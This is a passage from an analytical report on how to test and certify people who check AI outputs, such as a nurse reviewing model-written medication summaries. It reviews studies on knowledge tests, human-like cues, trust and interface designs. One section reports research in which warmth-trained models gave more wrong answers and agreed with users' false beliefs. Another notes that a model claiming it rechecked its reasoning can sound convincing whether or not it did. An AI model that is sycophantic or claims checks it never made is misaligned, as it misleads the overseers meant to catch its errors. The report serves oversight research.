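High scorers had the largest advantage over others when the chatbot gave no usable evidence. Lau and colleagues think this suggests that high scorers looked for evidence elsewhere. But "unsure" always counted as wrong, so someone who always guessed would get about half of the statements right, and someone who always answered "unsure" would get none. Part of the advantage may therefore come from a greater willingness to commit to an answer. In a hospital, "unsure" is often the best answer because it sends the summary to a pharmacist, so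 a test of overseers should give credit for it.

### What a certificate would have to show

Certification uses a score to make a decision about a person, so it needs more evidence than a research questionnaire does. Verí lists what is still needed before anyone uses such tests for consequential decisions: a justification for the pass mark, evidence that scoring is consistent, and an examination of how often people wrongly pass or fail.

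The 12-question short form of AICOS illustrates the problem with pass marks. Its developers tested 2,131 German-speaking adults, whose median score was 8, and set a low threshold at 4 and a high one at 11, near the 15th and 85th percentiles. A pass mark of 11 would select people who know more about AI than most German speakers, but nobody has shown how many errors such people catch. To justify a pass mark, the hospital could give the test to reviewers whose hit and false-alarm rates it knows, and find the score that best separates those who meet its standard from those who don't.

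Multiple-choice tests are easy to score consistently, but written answers are harder. Lau and colleagues had two AI models grade the same short essays about responsible AI. The grades agreed well (0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect), though both models could be making the same mistakes about what makes a good essay. When people took the critical thinking questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, their scores correlated at 0.65. If the pass mark were the median and scores followed a bell curve, about 27% of people would pass once and fail once.

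The share of certificate holders who are incompetent depends on both the test and the applicants. Suppose a test passes 90% of competent reviewers and 30% of incompetent ones. If 70 of 100 applicants are competent, 63 of them pass along with nine incompetent applicants, so one in eight certificate holders is incompetent. If only 40 are competent, 36 of them pass along with 18 incompetent applicants, and the share rises to one in three. An employer therefore needs to know the test's error rates and roughly what share of applicants are competent.

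To find those error rates, someone has to track how candidates perform on the job, including some who failed the test. Verí suggests examining samples of completed work after 30 and 60 days. The airport research set a precedent by comparing screeners' scores with their results in covert tests. The most relevant AI instrument in Verí's review is in a preprint by Bogart and colleagues on robotics training in the US Navy. They found that a scenario resembling the job revealed more about applied AI literacy than generic tests did. But their test covers one setting, and no instrument in the review covers all the skills needed to oversee AI agents.

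### When strength in one part should not offset failure in another

Suppose the nurse scores 95 out of 100 on AI knowledge, 90 on spotting wrong doses and 40 on spotting missing allergies. Her average is 75, so she would pass an examination with a pass mark of 70. Under non-compensatory scoring, she has to reach the pass mark in every part, so she fails. This is the right result if her job includes checking allergies. An examiner can also automatically fail anyone who makes certain mistakes, such as approving a fatal dose.

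Requiring candidates to pass every part of a test makes more competent people fail. If a competent nurse has a 90% chance of passing each of four parts, and the results are independent, she has only a 66% chance of passing all four. Letting candidates retake a part they failed reduces this problem but gives weak candidates another chance to pass by luck. Someone with a 30% chance of passing a part has a 51% chance of passing it within two attempts. Making each part longer is better, though more expensive.

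Verí favours trying separate requirements, but acknowledges that none of the reviewed studies compares them with a single total for workplace decisions. A sensible compromise is to set a separate pass mark only for skills essential to the job, which often won't include AI knowledge. If the nurse already meets the standard for hits and false alarms, failing a quiz about language models is a poor reason to take her off the job.

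### Knowledge tests as a first screen

A knowledge test is more useful before anyone has measured the nurse's hit rate. The full AICOS takes about 22 minutes and the short form much less, whereas getting a reliable score from planted errors would take weeks. Candidates also can't raise their scores just by claiming to be careful, as they can on a self-rating. Where the law calls for AI literacy, the results could help an employer document it.

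GLAT suits this purpose fairly well because it measures most precisely among people with below-average knowledge. Someone who doesn't know that a model can invent sources has little reason to check them. A short course can teach them this before the hospital spends money on a longer test. A high score should do no more than admit the nurse to the next stage.

A low score is a better reason to send people on the course than to reject them. Nobody knows how strongly knowledge tests correlate with skill at catching errors. If the correlation is 0.25, as it was between the critical thinking questionnaire and fact-checking, about a third of the people in the bottom 15% on the screening test would be better than average at the job.

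The questions also need regular replacement. One GLAT item from 2024 concerns whether a language model is likely to give an accurate summary of the latest market trends. The intended answer seems to be no, because the model's training data stop at a certain date. Many chatbots now search the web, so a candidate who knows the current tools well could answer differently and lose a mark.

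## Do human-like features make people trust an AI system too much?

Suppose the company behind the hospital's summary model gives it a name, a photograph of a smiling nurse and a friendly voice. The summaries stay the same, but the nurse who checks them might now approve more of the wrong ones.

In experiments, human-like features often make an AI system seem more human, but they raise trust much less reliably. Five experiments published between 2014 and 2026 examined this question, but none counted the errors that people missed.

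### The features and why they might raise trust

The table lists the main anthropomorphic cues, with invented examples from the hospital's tool. The explanations in the right-hand column are hypotheses.

| Cue | Example | Why it might raise trust |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "Grace" instead of "Summary Tool 2" | A name suggests a colleague with a reputation |
| Face | A photograph of a nurse | People read character and skill into faces |
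| Voice | The tool reads its summary aloud | Speech normally comes from someone with a mind |
| First-person speech | "I found no allergies" | "I" suggests that someone looked and will answer for it |
| Expressed feeling | "I'm worried about his potassium" | Someone who worries about a patient is probably careful |
| Warmth | "You've had a long shift, let me help" | Friendliness suggests good intentions |
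| Claimed introspection | "I went back over my reasoning" | It sounds like the report of a check, whether or not one took place |

Most of these explanations rest on a theory by the psychologist Nicholas Epley. He argues that people understand the world through what they know about humans, so a few human traits are enough to make them treat an object as if it had a mind. Eyes or a voice can be enough, according to Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014) extended this theory to trust. People think that someone who can plan and pay attention has more control over their actions, so they will presumably expect a machine that seems to have a mind to do its job better.

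Warmth may affect trust differently. *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (Reani, He and Bao, 2026) distinguishes cognitive trust, the belief that an adviser is competent and reliable, from affective trust, the feeling that the adviser cares. Only competence affects whether a dose in a summary is right. A friendly manner can even work against a system, since the paper cites research in which informal language made an adviser seem less professional.

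People can also trust a system without seeing it as human-like. *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 conversations between people and language models and found that a model's competence predicted trust but did not predict how human-like it seemed. Warmth and cognitive empathy, the ability to grasp what someone else thinks and feels, predicted both. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) likewise separates believing that a model has experiences, such as emotions, from believing that it is intelligent.

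The way people describe a product can also be a cue. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024) examines whether such descriptions affect trust. It gives the example of a computer "deciding" something, which presents the computer as both acting and thinking. A hospital could use such language in its training materials without noticing.

The most obvious cues may not do the most to make a chatbot seem human. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries chat with a chatbot for about four minutes, then asked what had made it seem human or not. People most often mentioned the flow of the conversation (32.1%), how well the chatbot understood their point of view (24.4%) and how fast it responded (22.5%). Fewer than 0.5% brought up consciousness, but 75% rated the chatbot as conscious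 when asked about it in a questionnaire. Some of them may have got the idea from the question.

A nurse who reads the model's finished summaries but never chats with it would encounter few of the cues people mentioned most. Giving the model a name would probably change little. In Reani and colleagues' experiment, a chatbot called "David" seemed no more human than one identified by a code. A human photograph had a small effect on how human the chatbot seemed, and a human style of conversation had a slightly larger one.

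### From a cue to a missed error

The photograph and the voice can harm patients only if they make the model seem more human and this makes the nurse trust it more. The extra trust must then lead her to accept wrong summaries she would otherwise have rejected, which lowers her hit rate. An experiment that ends with a trust questionnaire tests only the steps up to trust.

In a 2014 experiment by Waytz and colleagues, 100 people used a driving simulator. Some drove an ordinary car, some had a self-driving car, and the rest had the same self-driving car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice. During the second drive, another car pulled out and hit them. General Motors funded the research. Epley said in Behavioral Scientist's *Q&A with Nicholas Epley Part 2* that carmakers wanted to know whether people would be willing to trust such vehicles, so their concern was too little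 trust.

Later experiments used chatbots:

- Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, had 2,165 American adults put 20 set questions to a mock language model. Everyone got the same answers, either as text or as text with a computer-generated voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".
- In a second study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues had 2,400 people in six countries chat with different versions of GPT-4o. The most human-like version had a human name and emoji, varied its response speed, wrote informally and showed warmth.
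- Reani and colleagues gave 1,256 people investment advice from a simulated adviser, varying its picture, name and style of conversation.
- Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025), in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, tried to make a model seem less human. Each of 19 people at a university saw a single answer from GPT-4 in one round and ten answers to the same question in two others, one of which highlighted similarities between the answers. No human could produce ten answers at once.

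In the table, *d* is the difference between two group averages in standard deviations.

| Experiment | Did the cues change how human the system seemed? | Did they change trust? | Where the experiment stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waytz and colleagues | Yes, more human (*d* = 0.65) | People stayed calmer in the crash (*d* = 0.68), but stated trust did not clearly differ | Trust and blame |
| Cohn and colleagues | Slightly more human with a voice, no change with "I" | The voice raised accuracy ratings, but not overall trustworthiness | Trust and the intention to check answers |
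| Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | Yes, more human (0.39 points on a five-point scale) | No (*d* = 0.002) | Trust, measured in a game with real stakes |
| Reani and colleagues | Yes, more human (*d* = 0.35 between the two extremes) | No clear difference | Trust and perceived risk |
| Swoopes and colleagues | No clear difference | No clear difference | Trust |

### What the experiments counted as trust

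Waytz and colleagues' strongest result concerns how people reacted to the crash. They treated calmness as a sign of trust, and measured it by combining the change in each driver's heart rate with observers' ratings of how startled the driver looked. But a calm driver may still watch the road and brake in time. The researchers made the crash practically unavoidable, so the experiment could not show whether drivers with Iris would have been slower to step in. People in both self-driving conditions looked away less than 3% of the time, so there is no sign that Iris made them careless.

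The two self-driving cars also differed in more than how human they seemed. Iris explained the car's features and what was about to happen, while in the plain self-driving car the experimenter read out much the same script. Some of the difference in calmness could come from who was speaking. The difference in self-reported trust was small enough to be chance (*p* = 0.14), although Waytz and colleagues write that drivers reported trusting Iris more.

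People also blamed the car less for the crash when it was called Iris (*d* = 0.44), which was reasonable because the other driver had caused the crash. The experiment didn't test whether people are as lenient when the system is at fault. If they are, a nurse might be slower to report that Grace keeps getting doses wrong.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' measure has a different weakness in that it doesn't test whether people believe a chatbot's claims, such as a claim about a drug. They used a trust game, in which players decide how many points to entrust to a partner who may or may not repay them. People entrusted almost exactly the same amount to the most and least human-like chatbots. With about 600 people in each group, the true difference is probably no larger than 0.12 standard deviations in either direction. This is good evidence that the human-like cues had little effect on people's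 trust that a chatbot would share points fairly.

After each answer, Cohn and colleagues also asked people whether they would check it against other sources, a question that comes closer to the nurse's job. Neither the voice nor the word "I" had a general effect on their replies, even though people who heard the voice thought the answers more accurate. But what people say they would check is weak evidence of what they do check during a busy shift.

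The voice result seems fairly robust among Americans. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared 1,530 adults from four generations using the same cues. According to Google Research's summary, the voice consistently made the system seem more human and its answers seem more accurate, regardless of generation. The design is so similar to that of the 2024 experiment that the two may share participants, in which case the 2026 study isn't an independent confirmation.

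### Why people who see a system as human also trust it

Human-likeness appears to affect trust much more in correlations than in experiments. In Reani and colleagues' data, people who found the adviser more human also trusted it more, both cognitively (*r* = 0.39) and affectively (*r* = 0.59). In Cohn and colleagues' experiment, each extra point on a 25-point human-likeness scale went with about 30% higher odds of a better trust rating.

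These correlations don't show that people trust a system because it seems human. Someone who likes technology may give a chatbot high marks for everything, and someone who already trusts it may come to think of it as a colleague. The measures of human-likeness and trust also overlap. Cohn and colleagues' human-likeness score includes a rating of competence, and Waytz and colleagues asked how smart the car was and how well it could plan a route. Anyone who thinks highly of a system's abilities will therefore rate it high on both human-likeness and trust.

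Random assignment avoids these problems because the researchers decide who sees which cues. Reani and colleagues found no significant differences in either kind of trust between their eight versions of the adviser. They take this as a sign that cues influence trust indirectly, through how human the adviser seems to each person.

Their experiment was too small to test this well. The most human-like version seemed only 0.35 standard deviations more human than the most machine-like one. If human-likeness caused trust as strongly as the correlation of 0.39 suggests, cognitive trust should have differed by 0.35 × 0.39, or about 0.14 standard deviations. With about 157 people per version, chance would often produce a difference nearly that large. The result is therefore compatible with a small effect or none, but it does rule out a large effect of a photograph, a name and a friendly style on how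 far people trust financial advice.

The experiments may disagree because only some of the human-like features made the system seem more competent. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' cues made the chatbot seem more human but no more intelligent or competent, and trust stayed the same. They suggest that human-likeness raises trust only when people also think the system is capable and shares their goals. In the driving simulator, the name and voice made people rate the car as smarter and better able to anticipate events, and drivers were calmer. A talking car may have seemed more technically impressive in 2014 than it would now, when many products talk. This explanation also fits Kadambi and colleagues' findings, but none of the experiments tested it by varying competence and human-likeness separately.

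Evidence from robots supports the link more strongly. Reani and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of human–robot interaction that found a robust positive effect of anthropomorphism on trust. However, robots have bodies and often move around, so the result may not apply to text on a nurse's screen. An effect on trust also doesn't show that people rely on the system too much.

Reviews of this literature can overstate what it shows. In Cohn and colleagues' study, the voice had no effect on ratings of risk, and the word "I" lowered them for questions about medications but raised them for questions about careers. Reani and colleagues nevertheless describe these results as clear evidence that human-likeness makes people see less risk. In Reani and colleagues' own data, people who found the adviser more human considered its recommendation slightly riskier overall (*r* = 0.10), even though greater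 cognitive trust went with lower perceived risk.

### Differences by culture, task and knowledge

The same cues may have opposite effects in different countries. In Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' experiment, human-like design raised stated trust among Brazilians. Stated trust fell among Japanese participants who used the version with a human name, emoji and informal style but little warmth. One might have expected the reverse, because Japanese culture is commonly thought to be more open to seeing spirit in objects. The researchers suggest that people who are used to human-like machines may be quicker to notice when the effect is artificial.

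These country results are tentative. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, and the researchers compared three versions with the most machine-like one on six outcomes in six countries, making 108 comparisons. If the cues had no effect anywhere, about five of these would still be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The results give a hospital with an international staff a reason to check for differences, but not to assume that its Brazilian nurses trust AI too easily.

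The effect also depends on the task. When Cohn and colleagues' system used "I", people thought its answers about medications were more accurate and less risky to rely on, but thought its career advice was less accurate and riskier. The medication result gives hospitals a reason to be careful. The voice, however, increased accuracy ratings less for medications than for general health questions, so a test can't substitute one cue for another, even if they seem similar.

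Knowledge of the subject may weaken the link between human-likeness and trust. Reani and colleagues found a weaker link among people who said they knew a lot about finance. But the researchers did not test this knowledge, and people who rated their own knowledge highly also tended to find the adviser more human (*r* = 0.26) and to feel more affective trust in it (*r* = 0.33). Overconfidence could explain part of these results as easily as expertise could.

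### Can an interface make a model seem less human?

If human-like features make people trust a model too much, one remedy is to show them that it works differently from a person. Language models choose words partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. Swoopes and colleagues expected that showing ten answers at once would reveal this variation and help people judge how much to trust the model.

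The interviews suggest that variation in a model's answers can have either effect. One participant who saw conflicting answers to a logic puzzle concluded that the model didn't know what it was talking about. Another rated the model as very lifelike because its answers varied. Someone who saw ten consistent answers to a question about planets took the agreement as a reason to trust them. With only 19 participants, the lack of a significant average effect shows very little, but the interviews give reason to doubt that variation always makes a model seem mechanical.

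The logic puzzle also shows that the majority answer can be wrong. It asked which of three girls had an elder brother, and the correct answer was Clarissa. The single answer that participants saw named Keira, and in one version of the display, eight of the ten answers also named her in their opening sentence. Swoopes and colleagues could have counted how many people accepted the wrong answer, which would have taken their experiment a step further along the chain. Instead they analysed questionnaires and interviews, and only five people received that question.

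### When does extra trust become over-trust?

A cue that raises trust isn't necessarily harmful. If a nurse wrongly believes that half of an excellent model's summaries contain errors, a little more trust would make her belief more accurate. None of the five experiments compared people's trust with how reliable the system was, so they can't show whether the extra trust was justified. Cohn and colleagues, for example, did not analyze accuracy ratings separately for right and wrong answers.

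Small changes in trust can also have mixed consequences. The reviewer described earlier flags 80% of wrong outputs and 20% of correct ones. Suppose a friendly voice makes her want slightly more evidence before flagging an output, moving her criterion by 0.2 standard deviations without changing her sensitivity. Her hit rate then falls to 74% and her false-alarm rate to 15%. If 20 of 1,000 summaries are wrong, she misses about one more error and wrongly rejects about 50 fewer correct summaries. A hospital might welcome that change if the errors are minor, but not if one of them could kill someone.

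The voice would do more damage if it reduced her sensitivity, for instance because she listened to it instead of reading the patient's chart. Her hit rate could then fall without a drop in false alarms to offset it. To tell these effects apart, a tester needs to show people both correct outputs and planted errors, with and without the cue.

### Warmer models can be less accurate

Another problem with comparing a warm system to a neutral one is that warmth can change a model's answers as well as how people react to the model. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to make them warmer without changing the facts. They then trained five models on the rewritten replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy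 theories and medical questions.

The warm models gave wrong answers more often than the original models. The average increase was 7.4 percentage points in the paper's main analysis, although the abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points. On medical questions the increase was 8.6 points. The gap between the models grew to 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness.

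Warmth itself seems to be the main cause, because models trained on cold, direct versions of the same replies had error rates that ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. Telling a model to be warm, without retraining it, also tended to reduce accuracy, though less strongly and less consistently. The models in the study are now old, and newer training methods may preserve accuracy better. But most of the warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a hospital that looked only at those scores could miss the problem.

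This could easily mislead someone studying overseers. If a neutral model gets 10% of summaries wrong and its warm version gets 17.4% wrong, a nurse who catches 70% of either model's errors would let through 30 errors per 1,000 summaries with the neutral model and 52 with the warm one. Someone who counted only the errors that got through might conclude that warmth had made her careless, although she caught the same share of errors with both models.

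Warmth could also lower her hit rate without making her more trusting. If she mistakenly types that she thinks the patient takes 50 mg, and the model agrees because it tends to go along with users, she is unlikely to catch its error because it matches her own. Reliance ratios would miss this case too, since she and the AI agree from the start. Ibrahim and colleagues tested only the models, so their results don't show how often this happens to real users.

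The solution is to hold the content constant. This is easy with a name, a photograph or a voice, because the tester can attach each to the same text, as Cohn and colleagues did. To test warmth, someone has to write a warm and a neutral version of every output, and an expert has to confirm that both contain the same facts and planted errors. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues instead gave the chatbot different instructions in each condition and let it write its own replies. This hardly matters in a chat about food, but it would make a medical comparison hard to interpret.

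The same experiment left out some cues that might matter more in a hospital. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues told the chatbot not to claim a body or emotions, so their results provide little evidence about systems that express feelings. None of the five experiments separately tested the effect of a system claiming to examine its own reasoning. A nurse could reasonably find "I went back over my reasoning" more persuasive than a photograph, because it appears to be evidence about the summary itself.

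### Do the findings apply to trained overseers?

These findings apply only loosely, because none of the participants had the job of catching errors. They talked about everyday topics, asked set questions or sat in a simulator, and most spent only minutes with the system. The nurse has a patient's chart to compare with each summary, knows a good deal about drug doses and is looking for mistakes. This gives her better grounds for a decision than a voice or a face, so human-like cues may affect her less than they affect the public.

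Professional knowledge doesn't fully protect people, though. In the mammography experiment, even very experienced radiologists did badly when given wrong suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Familiarity with AI may not help much either. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no significant difference between frequent and infrequent AI users in how human the chatbot seemed to them.

Months of daily contact could also have effects that don't show up in a four-minute chat. Staff might stop noticing Grace's photograph within a week, or they might become attached to her. Swoopes and colleagues cite research by de Visser and colleagues in which human-like agents produced more "trust resilience": people's trust in them was harder to break. This could be a serious problem for oversight, because a nurse who has just caught several wrong doses ought to become more suspicious. A tester could plant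 a cluster of errors, with and without the human-like features, and record whether nurses check the next summaries more carefully.

A hospital could measure the effect on its own staff by choosing at random, for each shift, whether the tool appears as Grace or as a plain document viewer, while keeping the summaries and planted errors the same. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80% to 74%, it would need roughly 770 planted errors with each version. At nine per shift, that is about 170 shifts across both versions, or 17 for each of ten nurses, which is feasible for a large department but not for a small clinic. A clinic that can't run the test could leave out the face and voice, since a tool for checking documents loses little without them.

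## Which other interface features change how many errors overseers miss?

Besides choosing whether to give the model a name or a face, designers decide how smoothly its summaries read, how much explanation comes with them, whether they express uncertainty, and whether the nurse sees the model's answer before forming her own. For several of these features, researchers have counted how many wrong answers people accepted. The experiments on human-like features did not measure this.

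A remedy may make people better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones (their sensitivity) or only change how readily they call any output wrong (their response criterion), so its effect on correct outputs matters as much as its effect on wrong ones.

### Fluent text and long explanations

Language models write smoothly whether or not the content is right, so readers can no longer rely on clumsy wording as a sign of errors. An obvious remedy is to show the source next to the output. In *When Readability and Source Retention Diverge*, Mao, Shi and colleagues (2026) studied how people rate a text when they can compare it with the original. They showed 306 people, nearly all native English speakers, an English text and a second version described as its translation into Chinese and back. Some people read a version that ChatGPT-4 had written to be easy to read, and others read one in which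 a researcher had restored much of the lost content.

People rated the fuller version of simple stories higher (5.85 out of 7, compared with 5.27). For passages from Marcus Aurelius's *Meditations*, the ratings were almost identical (5.23 and 5.21), even though the easy version's content words overlapped only 14% with the original's, compared with 45% for the fuller version.

This is indirect evidence about oversight. Mao and colleagues asked readers to rate overall quality, so some may have noticed the omissions and preferred the easier text anyway. They also collected the ratings of the two versions in different periods instead of assigning people at random, and used only two texts at each level of difficulty. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a hospital can solve the problem by putting a dense chart next to each summary.

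Explanations can lead overseers to miss more errors. In an experiment with 308 people, *Fostering appropriate reliance on large language models* reports that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, as a shift in the criterion would. People relied less on wrong answers when the system gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, probably because both gave them something to check.

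The length of an explanation has a similar effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 179 people each estimated how likely a model was to be right on 40 answers. Some answers came with a long explanation (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), some with a short one, and some with only a statement of how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers that had longer explanations.

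But they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues measured this as the chance that someone rates a randomly chosen right answer higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 means guessing. The figure was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none. If the bell-curve model holds, these correspond to a *d*′ of about 0.14 and 0.25.

Most of these people lacked the knowledge to check the answers, so the result applies best to outputs outside the overseer's expertise. A nurse who knows drug doses might find the flaw in a long explanation. The experiment also measured how confident people were in the answers, not whether they accepted them. But a nurse who flags only what she feels unsure about would flag less if every summary came with a page of reasoning.

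### Expressions of doubt

People rely on a model's answers much more when it sounds sure. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people never relied on answers that began "I'm not completely sure, maybe it's", but relied on 96% of those that began "I am certain it's". Such wording helps an overseer only if the model sounds unsure when it is wrong.

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, tested two ways for an AI system to express doubt. They gave 404 online workers eight yes-or-no medical questions, and most also saw answers from an AI system that was wrong on half of the questions. For some people, half of the answers began with first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but…"), while for others the doubt was impersonal ("It's unclear, but…").

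| Group | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 64.7% | 77.9% |
| AI, no doubt expressed | 33.0% | 88.5% |
| AI, impersonal doubt | 40.1% | 88.7% |
| AI, first-person doubt | 47.8% | 90.2% |

When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, it helped people reject its wrong answers without making them reject more of its right ones. They still did much worse on the AI's errors than people who had no AI. Impersonal expressions of doubt had no clear effect on overall accuracy. The separate results for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis, so they need to be replicated. Using the word "I" didn't make the system seem more human, but it made people less willing to use the system.

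Kim and colleagues added the doubt regardless of whether the answer was right, so the phrase didn't indicate which answers were wrong. It may have worked by making people more careful in general. Even when the AI gave a wrong answer without the phrase, the first-person group answered correctly 43.6% of the time, compared with 33.0% for people who never saw any doubt.

Showing an AI's confidence as a number may reduce missed errors less than expressing it in words. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) asked people to choose healthier ingredients for meals, and told some of them how confident the AI was whenever it was unsure. They found no significant difference between this group and people who saw only the AI's explanation.

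Wording that matches the model's real confidence should be more useful. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only the judgments in which the wording fitted the probability the model had assigned to its answer. People's confidence then separated right answers from wrong ones better than it did with the models' default explanations. Their own answers to the multiple-choice questions didn't improve, presumably because they knew too little to replace a wrong answer with a right one. That lack of knowledge matters less for a nurse who can send a doubtful summary to a pharmacist. But she may check confidently worded summaries less, and miss the errors in them.

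Designers can also choose where to show uncertainty. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares marking single words, marking parts of the reasoning, and giving one rating for the whole response. If a dose were marked, the nurse would know what to check, whereas from a rating for the whole summary she would know only that something may be wrong. But marking words could also draw her attention away from an omission, such as a missing allergy, because there is no word to mark.

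### Making people think before they see the answer

Buçinca and colleagues were mainly interested in cognitive forcing, meaning design features that push people to think for themselves. They showed 199 people pictures of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it.

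When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people who immediately saw its suggestion followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those in the forcing designs. But overall accuracy hardly changed (56% without forcing and 57% with it). Since the AI was right on three-quarters of the meals, these figures imply that on those meals, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led people to reject some correct advice.

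The next table applies signal detection theory to this experiment and to two comparisons from Kim and colleagues' data. It treats each group as one reviewer, so the values of *d*′ and *c* are rough. A lower *c* means people need less evidence before they reject an answer.

| Comparison | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group that saw no doubt → group that saw first-person doubt | 33% → 48% | 12% → 10% | 0.76 → 1.24 | 0.82 → 0.67 |
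| Impersonal group: answers without the phrase → answers with it | 33% → 48% | 5% → 17% | 1.18 → 0.91 | 1.04 → 0.50 |
| Immediate suggestion → cognitive forcing | 36% → 52% | 28% → 33% | 0.22 → 0.49 | 0.47 → 0.19 |

The first two rows show the same gain in errors caught. In the first, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The phrase in the second made them more suspicious of whatever followed it, and they also rejected over three times as many right answers. Someone who looked only at the errors caught would recommend both equally.

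Cognitive forcing seems to have done some of each, though the gain in *d*′ depends on a small difference in overall accuracy that chance could have produced. It also helped people who enjoy demanding mental work more than it helped others. Among them, the share who followed the AI's wrong suggestions fell from 77% to 57%. Among the rest, it fell from 50% to 37%, a difference that chance could explain.

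Buçinca and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they trusted and liked least. A hospital that lets its nurses vote on a new screen could therefore choose the one with which they miss the most errors.

### Timing the remedy to the overseer's trust

If forcing people to think makes them reject some correct advice, a designer could do it only when they are likely to accept too much of the AI's advice. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this with lay people answering science questions and with doctors, who rated their trust in the AI after each diagnosis. When a participant's trust was above 8 out of 10, the system added a reason why its answer might be wrong. In a separate experiment, it added an argument in favour of its answer when trust was below 5.

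When people's trust was high, the warnings reduced over-reliance (accepting wrong answers) by 10–23% across three settings. The sum of the error rates for accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones fell by 19–36%. In the setting where the sum fell by 36%, people must also have rejected fewer right answers, because over-reliance fell by at most 23% in any setting. This suggests that the warnings improved people's judgement rather than making them more suspicious in general. Showing the warnings all the time helped less, and in one setting people with high trust did worse than with no warnings.

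People with high trust in the AI over-relied on it less when they had to wait ten seconds before making their final decision, even though the pause gave them no extra information. Showing people with low trust a message that said "The AI is thinking" didn't help.

Srinivasan and Thomason then combined both kinds of explanation using a real language model, with 30 people in each group. When trust was high, people accepted 42.4% of the wrong answers that contradicted their own, down from 56.4%. When trust was low, they rejected 44.4% of the right ones, down from 65.1%. Both figures could have improved without any gain in sensitivity if trusting people simply became slightly more suspicious and suspicious people slightly more trusting.

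The method would be difficult to use in a hospital. It requires a trust rating after every case, and participants based their ratings on feedback that a nurse rarely gets. Srinivasan and Thomason also tried to infer trust from how the interactions had gone, but their methods were poor at detecting when trust was high or low.

### A score belongs to a person on a particular screen

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants rejected 33% of the wrong answers when the answers expressed no doubt and 48% when they expressed doubt in the first person. If the pass mark were 40%, the typical participant would pass or fail depending on whether the designer had added a few words of doubt. A certificate should therefore name the interface and its version.

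The test should run on the screen the nurse uses at work, with the same explanations, confidence displays and time limit. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave small groups of experts 20 minutes to check an AI system's marks on 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They would probably have scored higher on an untimed test of the same skill.

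The two-answer procedure for measuring reliance is itself a form of cognitive forcing and matches one of Buçinca and colleagues' designs. They also warn that people may pay more attention to the AI's output when examining it is their only task than when they are making real decisions. A nurse who does well on such a test may therefore do worse on a ward.

An interface that adapts to its user can show candidates different material on the same test, for example by showing warnings only to those who trust it. The tester can either make the interface show every candidate the same material or report the result as the joint performance of the candidate and the adaptive tool.

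The software should also log what people do, because their own reports of it are unreliable. Across the three groups that saw AI answers, Kim and colleagues' participants opened a linked source for 31–35% of questions, but said they had based their answer on reading the links for 64–72%. Some may have read only the links' titles. If the log shows that a nurse approved a faulty summary without opening the chart, she may need more time or a quicker way to open it. If she opened the right page and still approved the summary, the problem is more likely to be her knowledge or attention.

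### How to tell a design fault from a weak overseer

Suppose the hospital wants to compare its current screen, where the chart is three clicks away, with a new one that links each statement in a summary to the relevant line of the chart. It recruits 20 nurses and prepares two sets of 200 summaries, each with 100 faulty summaries and the same mix of wrong doses, missing allergies and other errors.

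Every nurse reviews one set on each screen, a week apart. Ten nurses start with the old screen and ten with the new one. In each group, five start with the first set and five with the second. Each set appears equally often on each screen, so a slightly easier set can't make one screen look better. Steyvers and colleagues rotated their explanation styles across questions for a similar reason. All the summaries are fixed in advance, so the model's output can't change between sessions.

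The drawback is that the first screen may affect how a nurse behaves on the second. Srinivasan and Thomason used separate groups to avoid this. The hospital can check for this effect by comparing the two screens using only each nurse's first session, though that comparison will be less precise.

A simple model of the results is

*d*′ᵢⱼ = *m* + *pᵢ* + *sⱼ* + *eᵢⱼ*

where *m* is the overall average, *pᵢ* is how much better or worse nurse *i* is than her colleagues, *sⱼ* is the effect of screen *j*, and *eᵢⱼ* is everything else, including luck. Testing each nurse on one screen can't separate *p* from *s* if nurses on different wards use different screens. Testing the same nurses on both can.

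Suppose the hospital requires a hit rate of at least 75% and a false-alarm rate of at most 10%, and gets these invented results. Everyone's false-alarm rate is 10% on both screens.

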